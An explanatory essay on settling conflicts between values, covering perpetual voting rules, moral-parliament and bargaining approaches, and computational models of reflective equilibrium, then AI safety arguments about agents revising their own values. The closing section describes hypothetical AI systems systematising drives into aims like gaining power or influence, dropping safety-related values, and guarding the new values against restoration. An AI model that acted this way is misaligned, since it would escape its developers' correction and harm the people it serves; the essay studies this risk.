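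Kindness wins four of the ten, whereas it would lose all ten if the adviser always followed the heavier value. The underlying weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, but the claims shift in favour of whichever value has won less than its share.

Counting losses instead, by multiplying each weight by one plus the value's past losses, works just as well with two values, producing the same ten verdicts, but not with three. Suppose the adviser also cares about brevity, and her weights are 0.6 for candour and 0.2 each for kindness and brevity. If every decision can satisfy only one of the three, candour gets about 71% of the decisions and the others get 14% each. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) reports more generally that no rule that weights voters by their losses alone gives every group its proportional share.

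Counting wins has a different weakness, which is that it includes decisions on which everyone agrees. Suppose the adviser first sees a hundred excellent poems, for which candour and kindness both call for praise. Each value then has a hundred wins, so one more makes little difference to its claim. Candour then wins 51 conflicts in a row before kindness wins any.

Lackner's Perpetual Consensus rule avoids this. After each decision, every voter gains one unit of weight, and those on the winning side together lose as many units as there are voters. A unanimous decision therefore leaves the weights unchanged. If the adviser had six votes for candour and four for kindness, candour would win the first, third and fifth of every five conflicts, and every vote would then be back at its starting weight. The rule also limits how long any voter can go without a win.

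*Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* (2021) shows that simple rules based only on wins or only on losses can satisfy at most one of Lackner's three basic fairness conditions. More complicated rules still involve choices about what fairness means. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2023) proves that Perpetual Consensus keeps each group's share from exceeding an upper limit, while Perpetual Phragmén keeps it from falling below a lower limit. The two rules are based on incompatible ideas of proportionality.

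### Compensation when winning strengthens a value

These voting rules assume that a voter who loses still counts as much as before. If winning makes a value stronger, compensation may or may not be enough to protect its rival.

With the unit gains from the last section, kindness fell from 40% to 20% of the total over ten equal-stakes conflicts. If the adviser compensates by dividing each value's current units by one plus its number of past wins, kindness wins four of the ten and ends with 40%. In the long run, its share settles at 37.5%.

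Percentage shifts are harder to offset. With the same 5% shifts as before, kindness wins the second, fifth and ninth conflicts and never wins again. Each time candour wins, its weight relative to kindness's rises by about 10.5%, but each win reduces its claim by less than the one before.

The adviser could prevent this by writing down her original weights and always calculating the claims from them. Kindness would then keep winning four conflicts in ten, even if she cared about it less. Using the written weights might not restore how much she cares.

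### Moral parliaments and bargaining

Philosophers have developed related methods for moral uncertainty, when a person is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) outlined a "parliamentary model" as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The adviser's position is slightly different, since she is sure that both of her values matter. But if her weights are used in place of these probabilities, candour gets 60 delegates and kindness gets 40.

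The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins. The supposed lottery gives small groups a chance of winning that they can trade. Kindness's delegates, for example, could give up their chance when little hurt is at stake in return for votes when a client would be devastated.

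In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner named Kira divides her credence among four moral views, represented by 100 delegates. The largest group, with 40 delegates, favours pork pie, but the other three strongly oppose it. One of them also strongly opposes linguine with clams. Lentil curry is the first choice of few delegates, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win.

This protection depends on finding a compromise or a useful trade. If the adviser faces ten conflicts with equal stakes and only two options in each, the delegates have little to exchange, so candour's 60 votes decide every case. A real lottery would give kindness four of the ten cases on average.

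Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. For each option, it takes each theory's gain compared with what would happen without an agreement, raises that gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. The option with the largest product wins. Suppose the adviser can choose candour with probability p and kindness otherwise, and each value counts a defeat as no gain. The product is

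p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4

which is largest when p is 0.6. She should therefore choose kindness 40% of the time, and she needs no record of past decisions to do so.

If what the parties want can be divided, they may not need a lottery either. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) discusses giving each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor whose two moral theories differ only on which charity to support, and considers the proposal that she give 60% of her earnings to global health. Similarly, the adviser could spend six hours a week on frank criticism and four on encouragement. But she can't divide a single verdict that has to be either blunt or gentle.

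### Mistaken values

A proportional rule gives influence even to values that deserve to lose. If the adviser gave a weight of 0.1 to impressing rich clients, the rule would settle one case in ten in favor of that snobbish aim. Lackner acknowledges that his argument for including minorities may not hold for high-stakes political decisions, especially where extremist opinions would harm society.

A defender of compensation can reply that the adviser remains free to lower a value's weight when she finds a good reason. If she concludes that snobbery deserves no weight, it wins no decisions. Compensation only stops past defeats from weakening a value the way an argument against it would. This is a good reply for mistakes she recognises, but until she recognises them, the rule protects bad values as well as good ones, and snobbery wins cases it would never have won with fixed weights and equal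 stakes.

Clients might also complain that the rule treats them unequally. In the ten decisions above, the second client receives a gentle verdict only because the first received a blunt one, even if their poems and feelings are alike. The rule keeps each value's long-run share steady by making each person's verdict depend on what happened to other people. That may be acceptable when friends choose restaurants, but it is harder to defend to a client who needed an honest answer.

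### Unequal stakes

A rule that counts wins also leaves out how much each win matters. Suppose kindness has 9 at stake with the first client and candour has 1, and the stakes are reversed with the second. If the adviser follows the table, she is blunt with the first client and gentle with the second, so each value gains 1. If she did the opposite, each would gain 9.

Lackner suggests that the side that considers an issue critical should win, and that the side that gave way should get higher priority later. This would solve the problem if everyone were honest about their stakes, but voters might exaggerate. They might also pretend to oppose an option that is certain to win, so that the victory doesn't count against them. Newberry and Ord can assume that their imaginary delegates are honest, but a real adviser may still deceive herself about how much is at stake.

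The adviser's original method of multiplying weights by stakes handles both clients correctly. Kindness wins by 3.6 to 0.6 for the first client, and candour wins by 5.4 to 0.4 for the second. The corresponding approach to moral uncertainty, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies a person's credence in each theory by how good an option is according to that theory. This requires a common scale for comparing the theories, and critics doubt that one exists. It can also let a theory with very little credence dominate if the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash bargaining is somewhat less prone to this "fanaticism", though not immune to it.

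### Where one decision ends and the next begins

If a poet brings the adviser a book of ten poems, she could treat it as one decision or ten. The poems and her weights are the same either way, but the verdicts differ. If she treats the book as one decision, she is candid about all ten poems, and kindness takes priority with the next client. If she treats it as ten decisions, she gives the poet six blunt verdicts and four gentle ones.

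Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining has a similar problem. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. On one, killing the one person is slightly better, but reducing extinction risk matters much more. On the other, helping homeless people is slightly better, but not killing matters much more. If Jenny makes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives both theories an average score of 0 on the paper's scale. If she makes them together, the solution is to let the two people die and fund work on extinction risk, which scores 9 for both theories.

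Considering every choice in a lifetime at once would remove the problem, but nobody could work out the answer. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when a decision has significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This makes the method usable, but some results still depend on how a person groups her choices. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this difficulty when the moral issues are separable. Partly for that reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of that approach in their 2019 draft, but in the version published in 2024 they call the comparison an open question.

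## Reflective equilibrium and the order in which conflicts are settled

The rules in the last section take an agent's values as given and divide decisions among them. In reflective equilibrium, a person revises the values themselves by adjusting her principles and her judgments about particular cases to fit each other. Once she has settled a conflict, her later judgments have to fit that decision too, so the order in which she faces conflicts could affect the values she ends up with.

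### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the method to explain how people can justify rules of logic. They change a rule if it allows an inference nobody can accept, and abandon an inference if it breaks a rule they can't give up. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and used it to defend his principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer, though even the firmest of these could change later.

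The adviser might hold the principle that she should always tell clients the whole truth about their work, but also judge that she should hold back some criticism from a grieving poet. She could add an exception to the principle, or decide that holding back would be a mistake.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match her initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as a theory of how criticism affects people. She may then reject judgments that once seemed certain. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

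Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added a condition that helps to separate erosion from a change of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he required background theories to have some support beyond the judgments that already support the principles. Suppose the adviser has grown blunt and now believes that clients are tougher than they look. This belief might give her an additional reason to care less about kindness if she formed it by following up with fifty clients, but not if she holds it only because it fits her blunt verdicts.

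### The objection that the route decides the result

One common objection to reflective equilibrium goes as follows:

1. There is often more than one way to make a person's principles and judgments fit together.
2. Which of these a person reaches can depend on which conflict comes up first and how they settle it.
3. The order in which conflicts come up is not evidence about which values are right.
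4. A method can't justify a result that depends on something irrelevant to whether the result is right.
5. Therefore, reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify the values a person ends up with.

Rawls accepted that a person might be able to reach several different equilibria, and that the course of their reflection might determine which. Defenders of the method therefore mostly dispute the fourth step.

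In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that two people could follow the method perfectly and still end up far apart because they began with different judgments, whereas a good method might be expected to bring careful thinkers together over time. The method would even let someone start from the judgment that killing at random is a duty. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* replies that the method can lead to reasonable commitments without a strong filter on starting judgments.

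A filter wouldn't solve the adviser's problem anyway. She is justified in valuing both candour and kindness at the start, but the order of her cases could still affect how much of each she keeps.

### Three replies

Some defenders appeal to wide equilibrium, in which psychological findings about order effects can serve as a background theory. An adviser who knows about these effects can correct for them, for instance by reviewing her cases again in a different order. How well this works is uncertain, since experiments have found order effects even among professional philosophers judging topics they know well.

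Another reply is that people can reopen earlier judgments. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) stress that every commitment and every part of a theory remains open to revision in principle. T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. The adviser could likewise return to her first blunt verdict and ask whether she would give it again. But this works only if her judgment is still sound, and after twenty blunt verdicts she may no longer notice what was harsh about the first.

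Scanlon accepts that both results may be justified if both routes survive this kind of review. He calls this pluralism and denies that it leads to relativism, because the claim that two views are equally well supported can be as objective as the claim that one of them is better.

Pluralism may save the method, but it doesn't rule out erosion. Suppose that weights of 0.4 and 0.1 for kindness are equally justified. An adviser who has moved from 0.4 to 0.1 holds a defensible view, but she had no good reason to move.

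### A model that balances three aims

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turn the narrow version of the method into a procedure that a computer can follow. An agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The logical connections between the sentences are fixed. The agent tries to do well on three measures:

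- Account is how closely the theory matches the commitments. It falls by most when a commitment contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it, and by less when the theory implies something the agent hasn't yet accepted.
- Systematicity is how much the theory implies relative to the number of principles it needs.
- Faithfulness is how well the agent's current commitments preserve her initial ones. She can add new commitments at no cost.

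Each measure has a maximum of 1, and the agent's total score is

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

These are the weights in the worked examples, but others are possible. The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest total. She then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats the two steps until nothing changes. No step can lower the total and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always stops.

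One of the worked examples uses seven abstract sentences. In the version below, two of them are the adviser's possible principles. The candour principle is to give every client a full and honest assessment, and the kindness principle is to spare clients any avoidable hurt. The other five sentences are about what she should do.

| Practice | Under the candour principle | Under the kindness principle | Her initial view |
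|---|---|---|---|
| List every weak line in a poem | Required | Optional | For |
| Tell a beginner that his plan will fail | Required | Forbidden | For |
| Read the work twice | Required | Required | For |
| Leave out a fault that nobody can repair | Forbidden | Required | Against |
| Phone a client after a harsh verdict | Optional | Required | For |

The adviser's revision takes four steps:

1. She adopts two principles, the candour principle and a separate principle of phoning clients after harsh verdicts. Her total is 0.986.
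2. She accepts everything that follows from this theory, including the rejection of the kindness principle. Her total rises to 0.989.
3. She removes the phone call from her theory, because the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of fit. Her total rises to 0.993.
4. She gives up her commitment to the phone call, which no longer follows from her theory. Her total rises to 0.998, and no further change would improve it.

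Phoning clients is compatible with the candour principle, and the adviser gives it up only because it doesn't follow from the simple theory that covers her other commitments. In the third step she removes the call from her theory, which raises systematicity by 1/49 and lowers account by 1/49. In the fourth she removes it from her commitments, which raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 1/49. Since the gains and losses are equal, she takes these steps only because systematicity is weighted above account, and account above faithfulness.

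Beisbart and colleagues consider such changes progress because the final commitments are more coherent than the initial ones. That is a good reason to drop the phone call only if a simpler ethical theory is a better one. Some philosophers reject the search for general principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the method in which judgments need only fit with each other. The adviser would keep the phone call in that version, since it conflicts with none of their other judgments.

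### One choice, two possible results

In a slightly different version of the example, the adviser initially favours leaving out faults that nobody can repair, so the two principles fit her commitments equally well. The model then chooses at random between a theory that combines the candour principle with phoning clients and one that combines the kindness principle with listing every weak line.

The principle she ends up with is path-dependent. After the first choice, she ends up with only the candour principle, stops phoning clients and decides that she must mention every fault. After the second, she ends up with only the kindness principle, stops listing every weak line and decides not to tell the beginner that his plan will fail.

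Ties of this kind are fairly common in larger simulations. Of 26,000 randomly generated set-ups for the model, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning a state with the highest possible total in which the theory and commitments match exactly. In 23% of those 13,621, the agent could reach more than one full equilibrium, depending on chance. Different starting points mattered more than chance. In 2,444 pairs, the two agents considered the same topic from different initial commitments and could each reach only one full equilibrium. They reached the same one in just 27% of these pairs.

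### How the initial commitments limit drift

Faithfulness compares the adviser's current commitments with the ones she held at the very beginning. If she has abandoned or reversed k of her initial commitments on a topic with N sentences, her faithfulness is

1 − (k/N)²

With seven sentences, losing one initial commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/49, losing two lowers it by 4/49, and losing five lowers it by 25/49. Each further loss therefore lowers it by more than the one before. If the model measured faithfulness only against her commitments from the previous step, five separate losses would each lower it by 1/49, and the scores would not show how far she had moved from her initial commitments.

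Keeping the initial commitments on record works like writing down the original weights, as described in the last section. It also lets the adviser recover a lost commitment, because she chooses the whole set again each time she revises it.

But the protection is weak when faithfulness has a low weight. At a weight of 0.10, losing five initial commitments lowers the total by only about 0.05, so modest gains in simplicity and fit can outweigh the loss. Giving faithfulness more weight would protect mistaken values along with good ones. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on the weights.

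The record also covers only one inquiry. Beisbart and Brun allow people to begin a new inquiry with commitments they inferred from a theory they developed in an earlier one. If the adviser reviews her practice every January, starting from the previous year's conclusions, then by the second year the phone call is no longer among her initial commitments, and leaving it out carries no penalty. Small losses could then add up over many inquiries, even though the model limits them within each one.

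### Ten agents with the same starting rule

Beisbart and colleagues give their agent all the relevant sentences at the start, but people usually meet conflicts one at a time. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate ten agents who work through cases one at a time without talking to each other.

A case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case can differ and still fall under the rule. For example, the adviser might decide when to soften a verdict by asking four questions:

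- Is the client a beginner?
- Is the client upset?
- Is the work personal?
- Has the client asked for gentleness?

The code YYYN describes an upset beginner with personal work who hasn't asked for gentleness. If that is her central case and her tolerance is 0.25, she softens her verdict for that client and for any client who differs in only one of the four features.

An agent is in equilibrium when it has accepted every case that falls under its rule and rejected all the others. Leaving aside rules that accept everything or nothing, cases with n features allow

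(n − 1) × 2ⁿ

possible equilibria, because there are 2ⁿ central cases and n − 1 useful levels of tolerance for each. The simulated cases have five features, which gives 4 × 32 = 128 equilibria. If two agents each picked one at random, they would agree less than 1% of the time.

Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can do one of four things:

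- move the central case
- widen or narrow the tolerance
- ignore the intuition and follow the rule
- postpone the case, which later returns without its intuition

Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare agents who usually move the central case, agents who usually change the tolerance, and agents who choose among the four options at random. They then count how many different equilibria the ten agents reach.

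| What the ten agents share | How many equilibria they reach |
|---|---|
| Little, and their starting rules differ | Close to ten on average |
| The same starting rule | Fewer, but the number rises as more cases come with intuitions |
| The same starting rule and the same ranking of features by importance | Slightly fewer again |
| The same starting rule, ranking of features, number of intuitions, order of cases and usual way of settling conflicts | Few, and sometimes only one |

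Intuitions increase disagreement because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gives the agents another chance to respond differently. Agents who change their tolerance have fewer options than those who move their central case, so they agree more often. But if they start with a low tolerance and intuitively reject several cases in a row, they can end up accepting nothing.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tested whether agents would agree more if their intuitions followed a pattern. Agents could have an intuition to accept a case only if it had a certain feature, and an intuition to reject it only if it lacked that feature. This increased agreement when few cases came with intuitions, but had no noticeable benefit once more than about a tenth did.

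Sharing a starting rule did more to keep the agents' final rules similar than seeing the cases in the same order. Even agents with the same starting rule and case order often ended up with quite different rules, because they settled conflicts differently.

### What happens when nobody can reopen a verdict

In this simulation, an agent can never reconsider a case it has accepted or rejected, so any later change to the rule has to respect every earlier verdict. If no permitted change would fit a new intuition, the agent sets the intuition aside.

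This can make the order of cases decisive. Suppose the adviser starts with the rule above and sees three clients.

- The poet is experienced and calm, has brought personal work and hasn't asked for gentleness (NNYN).
- The shopkeeper is an upset beginner who has brought a business plan and asked for gentleness (YYNY).
- The novelist is experienced and upset, and has brought personal work and asked for gentleness (NYYY).

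The poet, the shopkeeper and the novelist each differ from the central case in two features, so under the rule the adviser should be blunt with each of them. She has no intuition about the poet or the shopkeeper, but she feels strongly that she should be gentle with the novelist. The smallest change that would allow this is to move her central case to either NYYN or YYYY.

If she has already been blunt with the poet, she can't choose NYYN, because that rule would have required a gentle verdict for him. She chooses YYYY, and the shopkeeper gets a gentle verdict when he arrives. If the shopkeeper comes first and the poet last, she has to choose NYYN, and the poet gets the gentle verdict.

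Baumgaertner and Lassiter did not let agents reopen settled cases, so that every agent would be certain to reach an equilibrium. They argue that real people, who lack this certainty and other advantages, would find it even harder to reach a shared equilibrium. But the ban on reopening cases may also make agreement harder, because it makes accidental early decisions permanently binding. The results therefore apply more directly to a court bound by its earlier rulings than to a person who can change her mind about past cases.

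Reopening earlier verdicts would not always produce a single answer. If the adviser could reconsider all three verdicts together, the order of the clients would no longer force her choice, but both new rules would still fit her one intuition equally well. The model of Beisbart and colleagues lets agents revise any commitment, and it also settles some ties at random.

### Learning from other people's verdicts

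In a later model, seven agents start with different central cases and look for one correct rule. When an agent settles a case, it announces the verdict to its neighbours. A neighbour that hasn't settled that case may use the verdict to break a tie between its own rule and intuition, by trying to change whichever one conflicts with the verdict. If it has no intuition about the case, it may adjust its rule to fit. It never simply copies the verdict or reopens an earlier case.

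In one version, the agents had intuitions about only three cases between them, which were enough to identify the correct rule. Communication made it more likely that the largest group of agreeing agents had found that rule, especially when every agent had all three intuitions. But the groups that found it had only 1.7 members on average, compared with 4.2 when the intuitions covered all 32 cases. When every agent had all 32 intuitions, communication made practically no difference.

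Precedents can therefore bring agents closer together, but how they reach agreement still depends on chance. The next agent to announce a verdict is picked at random, and its announcement can change how the others revise their rules. If a group of advisers all learned from whoever happened to speak first, they might agree more, but their shared view could depend on who that was.

### Whether the weaker value loses more often

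These simulations show that agents who reflect carefully can reach many different end points, but not whether weaker values tend to lose. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents have a single rule and no competing values, and counting equilibria doesn't measure which direction the agents moved in.

Suppose two groups of ten advisers all start with kindness at 40%. The first group resembles Pólya's urn: its advisers end up at ten different levels between 10% and 70%, with an average of 40%. Those in the second end up at ten different levels between 5% and 30%. Each group has reached ten equilibria, but kindness has declined overall only in the second.

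A simulation could test for systematic loss by linking six in ten intuitions to candour and four in ten to kindness, then checking whether kindness supports fewer than four in ten final verdicts. To test for compounding, researchers could force the first verdicts, as with the urn.

The model of Beisbart and colleagues comes closer, because it shows one way a minority value could be at a disadvantage. In the first adviser example, the candour principle covers four of her five initial views and the kindness principle covers two, with one view covered by both. She ends up keeping only the views that follow from candour. A strong preference for simple theories can thus lead her to give up the principle that covers fewer of her views entirely.

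The example contains a brief compounding loss. The adviser has no reason to give up her commitment to the phone call while it is part of her theory, but once she removes it from the theory, giving up the commitment raises her total. But the process stops there, and a different choice of weights would have prevented it. When the two principles start out equally well supported, kindness is as likely to win as candour.

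## Arguments about AI agents that reflect on their own values

In the last section, a simulated adviser gave up phoning her clients because a simpler theory covered the rest of her commitments. Some AI safety researchers fear a larger version of this in AI agents that can examine and revise their own values. Such an agent might start out caring about many things, including people, but care about only one or two of those things after making its values consistent.

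The argument has four premises:

1. Training gives the agent many drives, each of which influences it only in certain situations.
2. When the agent reflects, it looks for a consistent set of values that settles the conflicts between its drives.
3. Some drives have much more influence over this reflection than others.
4. Once the agent has dropped a drive, it doesn't get it back.

If all four premises are true, the agent keeps the few drives that most influenced its reflection, whether or not it had good reason to drop the others. The premises don't imply that the losses compound.

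Suppose the adviser hands her clients over to an AI assistant. Training has given it separate drives towards candour, kindness, patience and brevity.

### Drives that depend on context

The first premise is central to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They describe human values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that are each active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, so they are more likely to recur in similar situations.

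The *Shard Theory* page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, also applies the idea to neural networks. In this account, a shard is a computation that steers behaviour, and reward strengthens the circuits that carry it out. A shard therefore doesn't become stronger just by winning a conflict. If kindness leads the assistant to soften a verdict but training doesn't reward it, the kindness shard stays as strong as it was.

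Language models express different values in different contexts, as the earlier comparison of questionnaires with dilemmas showed. *VAL-BENCH* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether models keep a stable stance on controversial issues across pairs of differently framed prompts. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) studies value preferences across responses of different lengths and calls for more robust ways to keep them consistent. But a model that applied a single value unevenly could behave the same way as one with several drives. To confirm the premise, researchers would have to find the separate drives inside the network.

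### Value systematisation

The second premise depends on the agent having a reason to reorganise its drives. Ngo (2023) suggests in *Value systematization* that agents may come to treat their earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data, whereas an agent revising its values balances simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

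His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Honesty can thus lose its independent weight in one step, without first being overridden in a long series of conflicts.

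Ngo gives several examples of what an advanced AI might do with the values it learned in training.

| Values the AI might start with | Broader value it might adopt |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
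| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in an idealised setting |

The last two look benign, and Ngo accepts that systematisation can be helpful. His concern is that it is hard to predict or detect.

A value that doesn't fit the new principle may be at particular risk. Suppose the assistant has five values that each take ten lines to specify. Dropping one would shorten the full specification by a fifth. If the assistant first merges the other four into a single ten-line principle, dropping the fifth value would cut what remains in half. Ngo suggests that an AI might discard a leftover value for this reason. Erosion could then compound, since simplifying some values would strengthen the reason to drop another. However, dropping the fifth value removes ten lines either way, so the merger matters only if the pressure towards simplicity depends on proportions.

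The strength that pressure would have is an empirical question. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, but training also changes them gradually, which favours existing values. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people because they will have less need to save space. He agrees that the whole account is very speculative.

### Whether consistency requires fewer values

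A commenter on Ngo's post asks why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would ever replace them with W, when it could use W as a shortcut in planning and still check the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to settle a conflict. For example, people may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person but wrong to push someone onto the tracks, while also thinking there is no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands. A broader value can settle such cases, but it changes the original values.

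Other commenters describe less drastic solutions. People often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. An agent could also keep both values by adding an exception, such as "kindness wins when the client is grieving".

Consistency doesn't require an agent to have few values, either. The adviser can use her fixed weights to settle every conflict consistently, provided she can measure what is at stake. The second premise therefore leads to a loss of values only if the agent also wants simplicity, or can't find a stable way to weigh its values.

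### Deleting a value that always loses

A commenter in the same discussion links losing conflicts to losing a value more directly. The commenter imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Killing someone in public would always lose him money and power, which matter more to him, so the urge never changes what he does. He might as well remove it and save the effort of considering it.

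If an agent knows that a value will lose every future conflict, deleting it changes none of the agent's decisions. But past losses can't prove that the value will always lose. If an AI assistant deletes kindness after a hundred losses in conflicts with equal stakes, it will be blunt with the next grieving client, even though kindness would have won in that case.

The commenter suggests a safer version for values that occasionally win, where the agent keeps the value but activates it only when it is strong enough to change the decision. The assistant would then ignore mild disappointment but still respond to grief. This protects kindness as long as the assistant can recognise the rare cases without first fully considering kindness.

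### Which drives control the reflection

Turner described how developers might train an AI to value diamonds, which he used as a simpler stand-in for human values. They would place a diamond at the end of tasks such as mazes and chess games and reward the AI for reaching it. Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objects that the AI would pick up many other drives during training, and that nothing ensures the diamond drive would prevail once the AI began to reflect.

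Soares argues that the result depends heavily on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might resolve it by caring about distant people as much as nearby ones, or by caring about nearby people as little as distant ones.

Soares also describes a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the unease may be what survives reflection. His objection therefore supports path dependence more than erosion, because reflection might strengthen a minority value as well as weaken it.

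A commenter on his post predicts more definitely that the final values will mostly reflect the one or few drives most closely connected to planning, such as a drive to gain power or do science. Other drives will seem to the agent like a craving for ice cream, which a person may feel often without considering it a moral value. The commenter expects many safety-related drives to fall into this second group, so the agent would treat them as quirks to plan around.

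Drives that concern the long term may have a similar advantage. After a night of heavy drinking, someone who wants to be productive has a reason to give up parties, but their desire for fun the night before didn't lead them to guard against that decision. Still, many people go on drinking for years. Friends and advertising keep renewing the desire, and some people make parties part of their identity, which turns the desire into a longer-term one.

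If these arguments are right, a drive's weight in everyday conflicts is a poor guide to whether it will survive when an agent revises its values. The assistant could favor kindness with most of its clients and still give it little weight in that revision. Observing how it settles ordinary conflicts would not reveal this.

### Bargaining, coalitions and foresight

In a reply to Soares, Turner argues that most drives needn't eliminate each other. If an agent has one drive to make diamonds and another to make staples, the two compete for materials, but the agent could use a different kind of comet for each. He thinks a drive is in more danger of being eliminated when it directly opposes what other powerful drives favour, as hostility to outsiders opposes kindness. Candour and kindness fall between these cases, because the assistant can favour candour with some clients and kindness with others,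 but sometimes has to choose between them in a single verdict.

Bargaining can also leave a drive worse off. Ngo warns that coalitions may leave some drives with almost no power. Suppose candour has 40% of the influence over the assistant's reflection, kindness 25%, patience 20% and brevity 15%, and that drives with a combined majority can remove another. The other three drives together have 60%, enough to stop candour from taking over, but candour and kindness together have 65%, enough to remove patience and brevity.

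If brevity is removed, candour's share of the remaining influence rises to 47%. If patience is then removed too, candour's share rises to 62%, which is enough for kindness to be removed without support from any other value. Each removal makes the next one easier, so the effect compounds even though the original levels of influence of candour and kindness never change.

Foresight could prevent this. Turner argues that an agent which mainly values diamonds will reject any plan it expects to weaken that value, because the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. Similarly, if the assistant predicted that removing brevity would eventually lead to harsher verdicts, its drive towards kindness would count against the first removal.

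This defence works only if the drive is active while the agent is reflecting. If kindness influences the assistant only when a client is visibly upset, it may have no effect when the assistant revises its values with no client present. Something similar may happen when moral philosophers leave fun out of their theories, despite caring about it in the rest of their lives.

Developers might be able to address this through training. Another commenter points out that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could have the AI reflect and reward it for reaching the intended conclusion. No one knows how far values learned in ordinary tasks carry over into reflection. Turner still considers the loss of drives a legitimate worry.

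### Whether a dropped value can return

Once the assistant has stopped valuing kindness, it has no reason of its own to start valuing it again. It now uses the foresight that would have protected kindness to protect the values that replaced it. A mistake can therefore become permanent even if the assistant remembers making it.

The loss could also spread to later versions. An agent might rewrite its own instructions or design a more capable successor, which designs another in turn. If each new version has an independent 90% chance of keeping kindness, the chance that kindness survives ten versions is about 35%. This is steady attrition, because the risk is the same each time. The loss would compound if each version also gave kindness less weight and so took less care to pass it on.

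But a dropped value can return if something outside the agent supports it. Developers could restore an earlier copy, or clients' feedback could train the assistant to be kind again. Ngo also describes value concretisation, in which broad values become more specific. Suppose an AI behaves well only to further a hidden goal that almost never affects its actions. Further training might replace the hidden goal with a direct concern for behaving well, because that is simpler. Ngo therefore doubts that systematisation runs in only one direction.

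The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for an agent that controls its own training and has no one to correct it. For a model that developers continue to train, whether the premise holds depends on what the developers reward.

### Orderly and chaotic reflection

Reflection is orderly if an agent reaches the same result whatever order it considers its values in. This could happen if the agent treats its values as uncertain and combines the evidence about them, much as the weights in Critch's theorem don't depend on the order of the observations. In chaotic reflection, the agent also has rules for revising its rules, and the result depends on which rule it applies first.

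Suppose candour is relevant to six kinds of case, kindness to four and patience to three others. The assistant has two rules for revising its values:

- If two values conflict, drop the one that is relevant to fewer kinds of case.
- If two values serve a common aim, merge them.

The order in which the assistant applies the two rules determines which values it drops, even though the values, cases and rules stay the same. If it starts with the first rule, it drops kindness and then patience, because candour is relevant to more kinds of case than either. If it starts with the second, it merges kindness and patience into "care for the client", which is relevant to seven kinds of case, and then drops candour when it applies the first rule.

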